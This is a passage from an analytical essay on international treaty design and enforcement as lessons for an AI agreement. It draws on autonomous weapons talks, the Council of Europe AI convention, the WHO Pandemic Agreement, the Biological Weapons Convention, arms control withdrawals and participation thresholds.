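Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, named the UN General Assembly as a possible place to negotiate if the Geneva talks failed. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, as the Red Cross recalled in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). With that support, a conference with a two-thirds rule could adopt a treaty over the objections of Russia, the United States and all six of the countries that prefer a voluntary text.

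Governments have negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons before. In 2006 its parties could not agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, so Norway invited willing states to Oslo. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

Three years later, in 2011, the United States and other large holders of cluster munitions backed a weaker protocol in Geneva. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and applied to countries with enormous stockpiles that the Oslo ban did not cover. About 50 states, many of them members of the ban, opposed the protocol because they feared it would make newer cluster munitions respectable. They could block it because the forum required consensus, the same rule that had prevented a strong agreement there in 2006.

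Whether those 50 states were right depends on how the Oslo ban has affected countries outside it. In 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, and in March 2025 Lithuania left the ban. With hindsight, a limit on the older weapons that bound the countries owning most of them looks more valuable than it did in 2011. But the American policy on landmines suggests that such a limit might not have bound them for long.

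A vote on autonomous weapons would probably produce a stricter text that fewer major military powers would join. Negotiators would also start from a better position than the cluster munitions campaign did, because the Geneva experts, including Americans and Russians, had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument before the November conference. Governments that move to the General Assembly can use that text, though they would first try to restore the phrases the United States and Russia removed.

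### What the Council of Europe changed for the United States

The Council of Europe's members drafted its AI convention over two years with the European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention aims to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

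Early drafts of the treaty applied the same duties to companies and public bodies. The United States and some other governments from outside the European Union wanted the treaty to bind public bodies and let each state decide how to treat companies. The final text, a compromise, applies its principles to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose, and it must declare which it has chosen.

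Two more changes narrowed the text. States do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes research on unreleased systems unless testing them could affect people's rights. The United States also secured a closed drafting group in early 2023, so the civil society organisations that attended the plenary meetings could not watch governments negotiate the wording. In March 2024 the European Union's data protection supervisor warned that the draft was so general that countries would apply it in very different ways.

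These concessions secured the American signature on the opening day, in September 2024, alongside those of Britain, Norway and the European Union. Canada and Japan signed later, but the concessions have achieved little else. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. By September 2026 only the European Union had ratified, and it does not count as a member state, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. Sud.ua, a Ukrainian legal news site, reported that the European Parliament had approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

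The only party to ratify, the European Union, also had the least to change because it already had a detailed AI law. This is the selection effect Downs and colleagues described. The outcome is worse than the simple trade-off predicts. A shallow treaty should at least attract members, but this one still needed four more to take effect.

For an explanation, Portfolio cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because its form is binding but its effect for now is mainly to express support. A government that signs can present itself as a champion of human rights in AI without yet changing its own laws. Ratifying adds work for ministries and parliaments and brings hardly any further credit. It would also start a conference of the parties, which could interpret the treaty, monitor how states apply it, and gradually build common expectations.

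The convention is also a practical test of Gilligan's reply. Its clause on companies lets states take on different duties, as he recommended, so in principle the European Union can hold companies to strict rules while the United States relies on lighter measures. But the European Union would have had its strict rules anyway, and the lighter measures can be whatever a government already does. Different duties remove the trade-off only if they require each state to do more than it otherwise would. The 1994 sulphur targets did this, but the clause on companies does not.

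### The Pandemic Agreement before and after the American exit

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted its Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks. The United States began withdrawing from the WHO that January and took no part in the final months of talks. The agreement might seem to show how a key state's departure from negotiations affects the resulting text.

The dates suggest otherwise. American diplomats took part for almost three years, during which the talks missed their first deadline, May 2024. The dispute that delayed them then is the same one that continues now. Poorer countries did not want to hand over samples of dangerous pathogens without a guaranteed share of the vaccines that companies would make from them. Countries with large drug industries, including the United States, Switzerland, Japan and the European Union, did not want to impose such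 duties on their companies. Four months after the United States left, a committee of the health assembly approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 countries abstaining, including Russia, Iran, Italy and Poland.

They managed this by postponing the dispute to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, due by May 2026. States cannot sign the agreement without the annex, according to the WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). That deadline passed too. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that after the seventh meeting, in July, developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, which would make it almost impossible to know which company owed anything to whom. Developing countries wanted enforceable contracts. The United States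 had left, but the remaining rich countries were defending much the same position.

In a pandemic, each "participating manufacturer" is to give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, tests and treatments as it makes them, at least half of that as a donation. The annex has yet to define "participating manufacturer", according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the WHO. A narrow definition could mean that the firm-looking 20% target applies to very few companies.

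Ramesh Thakur, a former UN official who opposes much of the WHO's work, wrote in May that the agreement masks "substantive disagreement over purpose and pathways". A Sense of Place Magazine's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2026), which quotes him, adds that African delegations blame the delay on richer countries' reluctance to make enforceable commitments, not on a lack of time. These critics want very different agreements but give much the same diagnosis. The lack of a common goal weakened the text more than the American exit did.

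The US exit will probably matter more once the agreement is in operation. Many of the companies that would develop a vaccine are American. They could still sign contracts with the WHO, but the US government would have no duty to encourage them to do so, or to let the doses leave the country in an emergency. Poorer countries can therefore expect less in return for their samples, which may be one reason they insist on contracts.

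The Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex was still unfinished in November 2026. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a report for an advocacy group that supports developing countries, Ramakrishnan (2026) writes that some delegations at the eighth meeting, in September, saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. The ninth meeting ended on 13 November without a text, though its Brazilian co-chair cited "significant progress", according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more sessions will follow between January and March. The new aim is to finish the annex for the May 2027 health assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty states must then ratify the agreement before it enters into force.

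### Whether weak agreements grow

Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who co-chaired the original pandemic talks and now co-chairs those on the annex, said it is better to have something less ambitious than nothing, "because after that, we can build on that". In the same interview, reported in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), she called overlong negotiations risky because the diplomats and health experts who were there at the beginning move on. These points are in tension, since building on a modest agreement means negotiating for longer, and by then the people who remember the original aims may have left.

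The sulphur treaties are the best evidence for the hopeful side of her argument. They began with a 1979 convention in which European and North American governments promised only to limit air pollution and, as far as possible, gradually reduce it. West Germany and Britain had resisted anything firmer. West Germany changed sides in 1982, when Germans became alarmed that their forests were dying. Because of the convention, a forum, a monitoring network and a draft agenda already existed by then, although the convention had not caused the alarm. A uniform 30% cut followed in 1985, and demanding national targets in 1994.

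Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups write shallow first trade agreements because their members want different things, and they expect the trade-off to be absent in later agreements. This offers some theoretical support for starting with a weak agreement, but it assumes that others will follow, and governments disillusioned with the first may never negotiate them.

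The autonomous weapons talks fit the more pessimistic view. In 12 years the parties have made some progress, moving from discussing the subject to developing an instrument, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, insists that a binding text is still possible. But armies have begun to use such weapons in the meantime. Each two-year extension also lets reluctant governments point to the talks when campaigners ask what they are doing. Jimoh's analysis of the Council of Europe treaty suggests the same mechanism, since governments got most of the credit for that treaty when they signed it.

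A weak agreement seems most likely to grow stronger when officials have a standing reason to meet and an event changes a reluctant government's interests, as the dying forests did. Negotiators can arrange the meetings but can't bring about the change in interests. For AI, an accident might do so, though the break-in at Hugging Face was not enough to change Washington's position.

The possibility that an agreement will grow stronger can also deter reluctant governments. Portfolio attributes the slow ratification of the Council of Europe treaty partly to the concern that its conference of parties might develop shared expectations over time. A similar worry lay behind the American vote against the 2025 resolution on military AI. A founding text that explicitly provides for its own strengthening may therefore put off the states that a weak text was meant to attract. If its drafters leave such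 provisions out, the states that join will need a new mandate to strengthen it, and under a consensus rule any one of them can refuse.

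## What happens when an agreement is not enforced

An agreement with strong terms can also fail if some of the states that accept it quietly ignore it. The November agreement on autonomous weapons is weak because it commits governments only to two more years of talks, so an army could deploy any weapon without breaking it. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention make a stronger promise, never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, yet the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that sponsored the convention, broke that promise for about two decades.

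These failures need different remedies. Negotiators can strengthen a weak text by rewriting it, but better wording won't help if nobody detects or punishes violations.

### Why a broken treaty might be worse than none

Some critics argue that an unenforced treaty does harm because governments that comply give something up, those that cheat gain an advantage over them, and the public stops worrying about a problem it thinks governments have solved. R Street's case against binding AI rules with China rests on the first two points. More generally, Poirier and Hoffman warn in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without means of enforcement, and may cause unintended harm.

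Honest governments sometimes keep to an agreement long after a rival has stopped. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, but it stayed in the treaty until August 2019, while Russia deployed the missile. The United States could have left sooner, because international law lets a state suspend a two-party treaty after a serious breach by the other side, but it did not suspend the treaty until February 2019. It tested a missile of the banned range 16 days after the treaty ended. Staying in the treaty had delayed it by about five years.

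States with independent courts also face enforcement at home that other states do not. In 1990, Congress made it a crime for anyone under American jurisdiction to develop biological weapons. A similar law on AI would let prosecutors pursue an American laboratory, but nobody could count on a Chinese court to stop a project that China's leaders had ordered.

The harm from cheating depends on whether the main danger is an accident or a rival gaining a decisive lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals would each run 10 risky projects without a treaty, and that a treaty allows each of them 2. If one obeys and the other secretly runs 8, the world has 10 projects instead of 20, which roughly halves the risk of an accident. But the cheat now has four times as many projects as its rival, when without the treaty they would have been level. Someone who mainly fears an accident should therefore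 prefer the broken treaty to none, while someone who mainly fears a rival's lead should prefer no treaty. American officials tend to fear a rival's lead, and the governments behind the Call seem to fear an accident.

Many breaches, such as filing a required plan late, also give a government no advantage over others. Members of the Paris Agreement on climate change had to submit new national plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September, according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

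There is little evidence on whether treaties make the public complacent. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that after the autonomous weapons talks in November, campaigners told reporters the result was watered down and merely postponed the problem. But campaigners follow these talks for a living, and legislators who don't may assume that signing an AI treaty settles the matter and refuse to fund monitoring.

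### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) points out that it still has no independent inspection body. The American and British governments accepted a treaty without one largely because they thought that biological weapons had little military value and that nobody could check every laboratory. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

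In 1973 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, which hid weapons research inside apparently civilian pharmaceutical institutes. The wider programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed more than 60 people. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, thought this was plausible until his team visited in 1992 and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant when the spores escaped.

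The programme came to light only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years because it would not open its military sites. Finke notes that in 2025 the US State Department still alleged violations by Russia and North Korea.

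This case supports the harm argument less than one might expect. The United States had already renounced these weapons, so it gave up very little because of the treaty. The Soviet Union spent heavily on weapons that it never used against a nuclear-armed enemy, so it is hard to see what it gained. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. An inspectorate might have weakened that belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

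The public had some warning, because the American government raised the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1980 and repeatedly accused Moscow in the years that followed. But outsiders had no right to visit the city, so 13 years after the accident scientists were still arguing about whether infected meat had caused the outbreak.

#### The attempt to add inspections

Members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. It would have required them to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits, and it would have let them request investigations of suspected breaches. The chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a complete compromise text in the spring of 2001.

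On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that its inspections would not catch a determined cheater and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The negotiating group worked by consensus, so the talks collapsed. These objections match the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, but the American government had also lost interest in amending the text, and that December it tried to end the group's mandate.

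A Biological Weapons Convention working group is again discussing verification and will report to a conference of all members in 2027. At its August 2026 session, delegates made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but remained deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The session closed with only a brief procedural report, and the convention's support staff circulated a new version of the draft final report six days later, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's last meeting is due to run from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

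The American position may have shifted. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. This is an odd proposal from a government that rejects international control of AI, and it would be worth finding out which inspections the United States would now accept.

#### What the treaty achieved anyway

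The convention has 189 members, and none has withdrawn. No government openly claims to have biological weapons. The Soviet Union had to hide its programme, and when Pasechnik exposed it, British and American leaders could demand that Mikhail Gorbachev honour an obligation his country had accepted. Without the treaty, the Soviet government could have answered that the programme was legal. Their pressure and the Soviet collapse ended at least the largest part of the programme.

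It is much harder to say how many states would have built such weapons without the convention. South Africa and the Soviet Union ran programmes while they were members, and Iraq ran one after signing. Other governments may have decided against such weapons because they are unreliable and nuclear or chemical weapons seemed more useful.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

A single case can't settle whether unenforced treaties work. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues tried to answer the question for treaties in general. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries, then pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

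Because the studies measured outcomes ranging from child labour to pollution, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This puts the results on one scale, but a Z-statistic depends on the precision of the estimate as well as the size of the effect. An estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 has a Z of 2. With a quarter as much data, the same estimate would have a standard error of about 0.2 and a Z of about 1.

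Only treaties on trade and finance showed consistent gains. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman add that some of the studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour and worse human rights practices. They suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them. Changes in measurement may explain part of these findings. The political scientist Christopher Fariss has shown that human rights monitors apply stricter standards over time, so a country's record can look worse even when its conduct has improved.

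The review found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies, was the only feature of a treaty's design associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This weakens the case that adding inspectors would be enough to rescue the Biological Weapons Convention. However, governments can hardly punish a breach that nobody has found, and inspections may help most when combined with penalties.

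The usual objection to such studies is that states choose which treaties to join. The dispute began over an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that those governments would have kept payments open anyway, so the rule screened states more than it constrained them. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can both screen and constrain states, and that selection explains little of the difference between the two results.

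If the states that join treaties are the ones already willing to comply, treaties will look more effective than they are. This bias weakens the good result for trade more than the poor results elsewhere. It also affects the evidence on enforcement, because states probably accept penalties more readily when they expect to comply. Some of the compliance attributed to penalties may therefore have happened without them.

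Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies found larger effects at signature than at ratification, and none at entry into force. He infers that treaties work more by changing what governments regard as normal than through their legal force. That would help the governments behind the Call, because a signature is much easier to get than a Senate vote. But France had already cut its sulphur emissions by more than the treaty required when it signed, and if many countries did the same, signing would appear to have an effect even if it didn't cause the cuts.

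Treaties from large negotiating forums tended to have smaller effects, and those from UN agencies had no measurable effect. Poirier and Hoffman call the evidence on forum size only suggestive. Trade treaties also come mostly from economic organisations, so a treaty's subject may matter more than its forum.

An average can hide treaties that work. The review also left out treaties between two countries, which excludes the main arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow and would exclude any AI deal between Washington and Beijing. Researchers disagree even about the much-studied Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six of 13 quantitative studies linked it to less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no link, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

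### Leaving instead of cheating

A government can often lawfully leave a treaty it finds inconvenient. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side could expect to attack without retaliation. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests.

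In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying it stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. He didn't accuse Russia of cheating. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never entered into force. The immediate damage was small, because Russia and the United States had signed a new treaty on cutting warheads only three weeks earlier. The later damage may have been larger. When Vladimir Putin unveiled new nuclear weapons in 2018, he presented them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

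New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed each to carry out 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, accusing the United States of breaking the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia said it would keep to the limits, but nobody could inspect its missiles. The two governments had used the only extension the treaty allowed in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

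Enforcement clauses would not have saved the ABM Treaty or New START. The United States broke no rule by leaving the ABM Treaty, and New START expired at the end of the longest term it allowed. Open withdrawal is still less harmful than cheating in one way, since it gives the other members time to respond. The Soviet Union never withdrew from the Biological Weapons Convention, and doing so would have revealed the purpose of Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons program.

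#### An exit from an AI treaty

Finke examines how states should leave a treaty that caps the computing power used to train an AI model. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, and that some state outside the treaty has less but still significant ability to build frontier AI. Finke surveyed earlier treaties, mainly on arms and the environment, and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has done its job. Most only set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

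Finke recommends that the treaty last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

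The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With a longer notice period, the outside state could finish building while the members were still bound by the agreement.

The same four-month notice period would leave the other members exposed if the United States or China withdrew, because the length of the tasks AI can complete may double in that time. A member that already had large data centres for running existing models could also prepare a training run during the notice period and start it on the day its withdrawal took effect. Finke's notice period is shorter than in nearly three quarters of 86 agreements that an earlier study examined.

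Finke warns that if companies expect a fixed-term treaty to lapse, they will spend its last months preparing to race. Any extension would also need agreement, so one reluctant government might let the treaty expire without breaking it or giving notice. Finke suggests letting a named subset of members decide instead, though the United States and China would both insist on being included. But expiry dates can also help. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and when its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, states without nuclear weapons used the occasion to get a promise that the test ban treaty would be finished by 1996.

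If no outside state could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty barred members from leaving before the end of 1936. It lasted until then, but Japan left at the first opportunity. Locking members in for a fixed period seems to work better than relying on them to stay voluntarily.

### Who would punish the United States or China

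Finke lists sanctions, an appeal to the Security Council and a system of shared keys as possible responses to a violation. In a shared-key system, members would jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could stop another's development by withholding its key. No such system exists, and the United States and China would each have to trust the other not to withhold its key in a dispute over Taiwan. Finke therefore assumes the worse case, in which reputation is the main reason for a great power to comply.

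The Security Council offers little help with enforcement because the United States and China can both veto its resolutions. The one attempt to use the complaint procedure in the Biological Weapons Convention failed even without a veto. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States ran military biological programmes in Ukraine and asked the Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia, three members voted against, and ten abstained. Most governments thought the charge baseless, and the episode shows that a rival can use a complaints procedure for propaganda.

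The United States and China could each hurt the other economically. In April 2025 American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145%, and China responded with tariffs of 125% and restrictions on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within five weeks both governments had agreed to suspend most of the tariffs. Sanctions over an AI violation would cost the country imposing them as much, and it would have to keep them in place for longer.

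The cheaper response would be to resume racing. Suppose that a state gets R in each period while both obey, P while both race, and T while it cheats and the other obeys. If the other side discovers the cheating after n periods and then races for good, cheating does not pay as long as

(T − R)(1 − δⁿ) ≤ δⁿ(R − P)

As before, δ discounts the next period. If R is 3, P is 1, T is 5 and δ is 0.9, the threat works when discovery takes up to six periods, but at seven, cheating yields more than complying. When Pasechnik defected, the Soviet Union had continued its weapons work for about 14 years after the convention entered into force. With AI, the threat could be even weaker, because a party that gained a decisive lead by cheating would already have won the race it was threatened with.

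Smaller members have sometimes punished a violator. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, after inspectors concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. But Syria was isolated and the penalty was mild. I know of no comparable step against a great power that left or ignored an arms treaty, and many of the governments behind the Call depend on the United States for AI or protection, or on China for trade.

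Participating countries may find it easier to punish companies than to punish governments. The European Union's AI law lets the European Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, whether or not the developer's own government accepts any international rule. Such fines could enforce a requirement to test models before they are sold in Europe. They would not reach secret government projects, or companies that would rather lose European customers than stop development.

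## Ways to design an agreement that can start without everyone

The governments behind the Call have little chance of punishing the United States or China for ignoring an AI treaty. They could still write a treaty that places almost no burden on its members until enough other states have joined, or one that puts states that stay out at a serious disadvantage. Negotiators have tried both approaches in earlier treaties, and the main proposals for starting an AI agreement with only some of the key states borrow from those treaties.

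### Participation thresholds

A participation threshold lets a government ratify early without the risk of being bound alone, because its obligations begin only if enough others ratify. But it also lets some states keep the treaty from taking effect by staying out, and the wording of the threshold determines which ones.

| Treaty | Threshold | Who could block it | Time from adoption to entry into force |
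|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 ratifications, covering two thirds of 1986 consumption | States with more than a third of consumption | 15 months |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 states, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | No single state at first, later Russia or Japan | 7 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Each of the 44 | Not in force after 30 years |

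American negotiators first wanted the Montreal Protocol to start only after countries accounting for 90% of world consumption of the ozone-damaging chemicals had ratified it. Any country with more than a tenth of consumption could then have held up the treaty. They settled for two thirds, which still assured American companies that most of their competitors would face the same limits. Enough states had ratified by 1 January 1989, the earliest date the protocol could start.

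The Kyoto Protocol, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions (United Nations, 1997, Article 25). The United States had produced 36% of those emissions and Russia 17%, according to the Sun Journal. Neither could block the protocol alone, because the other industrialised countries accounted for 64% without the United States and 83% without Russia. But after President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, a Russian refusal would have left only 47%. This made Russia's ratification vital, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*.

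Russia used this position well. Its target only required it to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and they had fallen by about a third since Soviet industry collapsed, so it could meet the target without effort and sell its spare emission rights. Later in 2001 the other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that this would help the protocol. Russia ratified in November. Once Australia had also refused, Japan, with 8.5% of emissions, could have blocked the protocol too, and it won a generous forest allowance. The American refusal did not stop Kyoto, but it meant that the willing governments had to concede more to the less willing ones.

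The test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors and had taken part in the final talks. Britain, Russia and China wanted to be sure that India, Pakistan and Israel would be bound too. India objected that the clause pressured it to join a treaty it had already rejected, and this was one reason it blocked the text in Geneva. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing. The treaty provides for conferences to speed up ratification, but they cannot lower the number required.

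Although the treaty is not yet in force, a preparatory commission in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

A threshold puts pressure on a holdout only if the willing states would do nothing without that holdout. In Barrett's model of stable treaties, each member stays because the others would stop if it left. But governments may have promised their voters that they will act anyway. The European Union passed its emissions trading law in 2003, when nobody knew whether Russia would ratify, and opened the market six weeks before Kyoto entered into force. Russia could therefore refuse to ratify without expecting Europe to abandon its cuts.

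### What players do in the laboratory

Economists have tested similar rules in experiments with volunteers. Each player gets a sum of money and can keep it or put some into a common pot that benefits the whole group. In *Voluntary Provision of Threshold Public Goods with Continuous Contributions*, Cadsby and Maynes (1999) used a pot that paid out only if contributions reached a threshold. When players stood to lose their money if the group fell short, a high threshold discouraged them from contributing. Groups did better when the experimenters promised refunds, especially if the threshold was high. A participation threshold protects states in a similar way, because a government that ratifies a treaty that never takes effect has not had to restrain itself.

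In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl let players set up an organisation that would make its members contribute to a public good. After seeing who had joined, the members voted on whether to go ahead. In theory, some players should have gone ahead while others stayed out and benefited. Players often set up organisations, which raised their groups' earnings, but they refused to start any that let somebody free ride.

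The US Senate refused in a similar way before the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997 it resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a treaty limiting its emissions unless developing countries also accepted limits in the same period. Senators mentioned China most often. A government that starts without a rival may have to win over legislators who think this is unfair, even where going ahead would benefit the country.

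Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, varied what members had to contribute. Few players joined when members had to contribute whatever was best for the coalition as a whole, and unexpectedly, requiring less did not attract more of them. Both membership and contributions rose when each member proposed a minimum and the lowest proposal became binding on all members. This supports letting the founders of an AI agreement set modest terms themselves, although the member that proposes the lowest minimum then determines how strict the agreement is.

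The players in these experiments were equals with small sums at stake, and none could ruin the others. The results are therefore a better guide to how middle powers might behave among themselves than to what the United States would do.

### Trade penalties and payments

After a treaty has passed its threshold, a state outside it can still free ride. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators dealt with this by restricting trade with outsiders. Article 4 required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from outsiders within a year, and products containing them, such as refrigerators, a few years later. An outsider that obeyed the limits could ask the members for an exemption, so a government could avoid the restrictions without signing.

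Members also had to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible, because a customs officer can't tell how a factory cleaned a circuit board. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty. Its members could refuse to buy AI services from an outsider, but they could hardly recognise every medicine or car its AI had helped design.

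Trade restrictions were not enough to persuade China and India to join the Montreal Protocol. Both expected to need the chemicals it restricted for millions of new refrigerators. In June 1990 the protocol's members agreed to create a fund that would pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. They promised it $160 million over three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

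Every UN member state now belongs to the Montreal Protocol. Its restrictions on trade with non-members probably helped, as Barrett argues, but the protocol had other advantages. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals, expected to sell the substitutes. The American government had calculated that protecting the ozone layer would benefit the United States far more than it cost. Since nearly everyone joined, members seldom had to use the trade restrictions, so it is hard to say how much difference the restrictions made.

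*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) tests whether a trade penalty could sustain an agreement to cut emissions. In its model, 15 regions decide whether to join a club whose members all charge the same price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. Without the tariff, no club that cut emissions by much was stable. With a tariff of a few per cent, nearly all the regions joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton. At $100 a ton, most stayed out even when the tariff was 10%.

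A simplified example shows why the carbon price matters so much. Suppose the tariff costs a region outside the agreement $10 billion a year. If joining meant a carbon price of $25 a ton, the region would cut emissions by 200 million tons a year, starting with the cheapest cuts, at an average cost of half the carbon price. Joining would cost it $2.5 billion a year, so it would join. Doubling the price doubles both the size of the cut and its average cost, so joining would cost $10 billion, the same as the tariff. At $100 a ton, joining would cost $40 billion, and the region would rather pay the tariff.

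A duty to test models before selling them abroad would be a small burden on an AI developer's home state, like the obligation in the $25 club. A halt to frontier training would end the United States' lead over China, and few trade penalties are comparable to that loss.

Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. He proposed changing international trade law to forbid retaliation, but nobody can enforce such a rule on the United States.

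### How the United States fought the shipping deal

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, offers a recent example of retaliation. It has 176 members with one vote each. In 2025 it considered the Net-Zero Framework, which would set two standards for the greenhouse gas emissions of large ships' fuel. Ships that missed the stricter standard would pay into an IMO fund, and ships that missed both would pay more. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries with the costs.

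In April 2025 American diplomats walked out of the IMO talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against any country that backed the framework. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) reports that 63 delegations endorsed it anyway and only 16 voted against. The IMO then needed a two-thirds majority of the treaty's parties present and voting to formally adopt the text in October.

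On 10 October three members of Trump's cabinet threatened countries that voted for the Net-Zero Framework with visa restrictions, a ban on their ships in American ports, commercial penalties and possible sanctions on officials, according to TerraDaily. A week later Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning the session for a year, and delegates agreed by 57 votes to 49 (WorldPorts, *Discussions on adoption of Net-Zero Framework adjourned to 2026*, 2025). Some of the 57 had supported the framework in April, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025).

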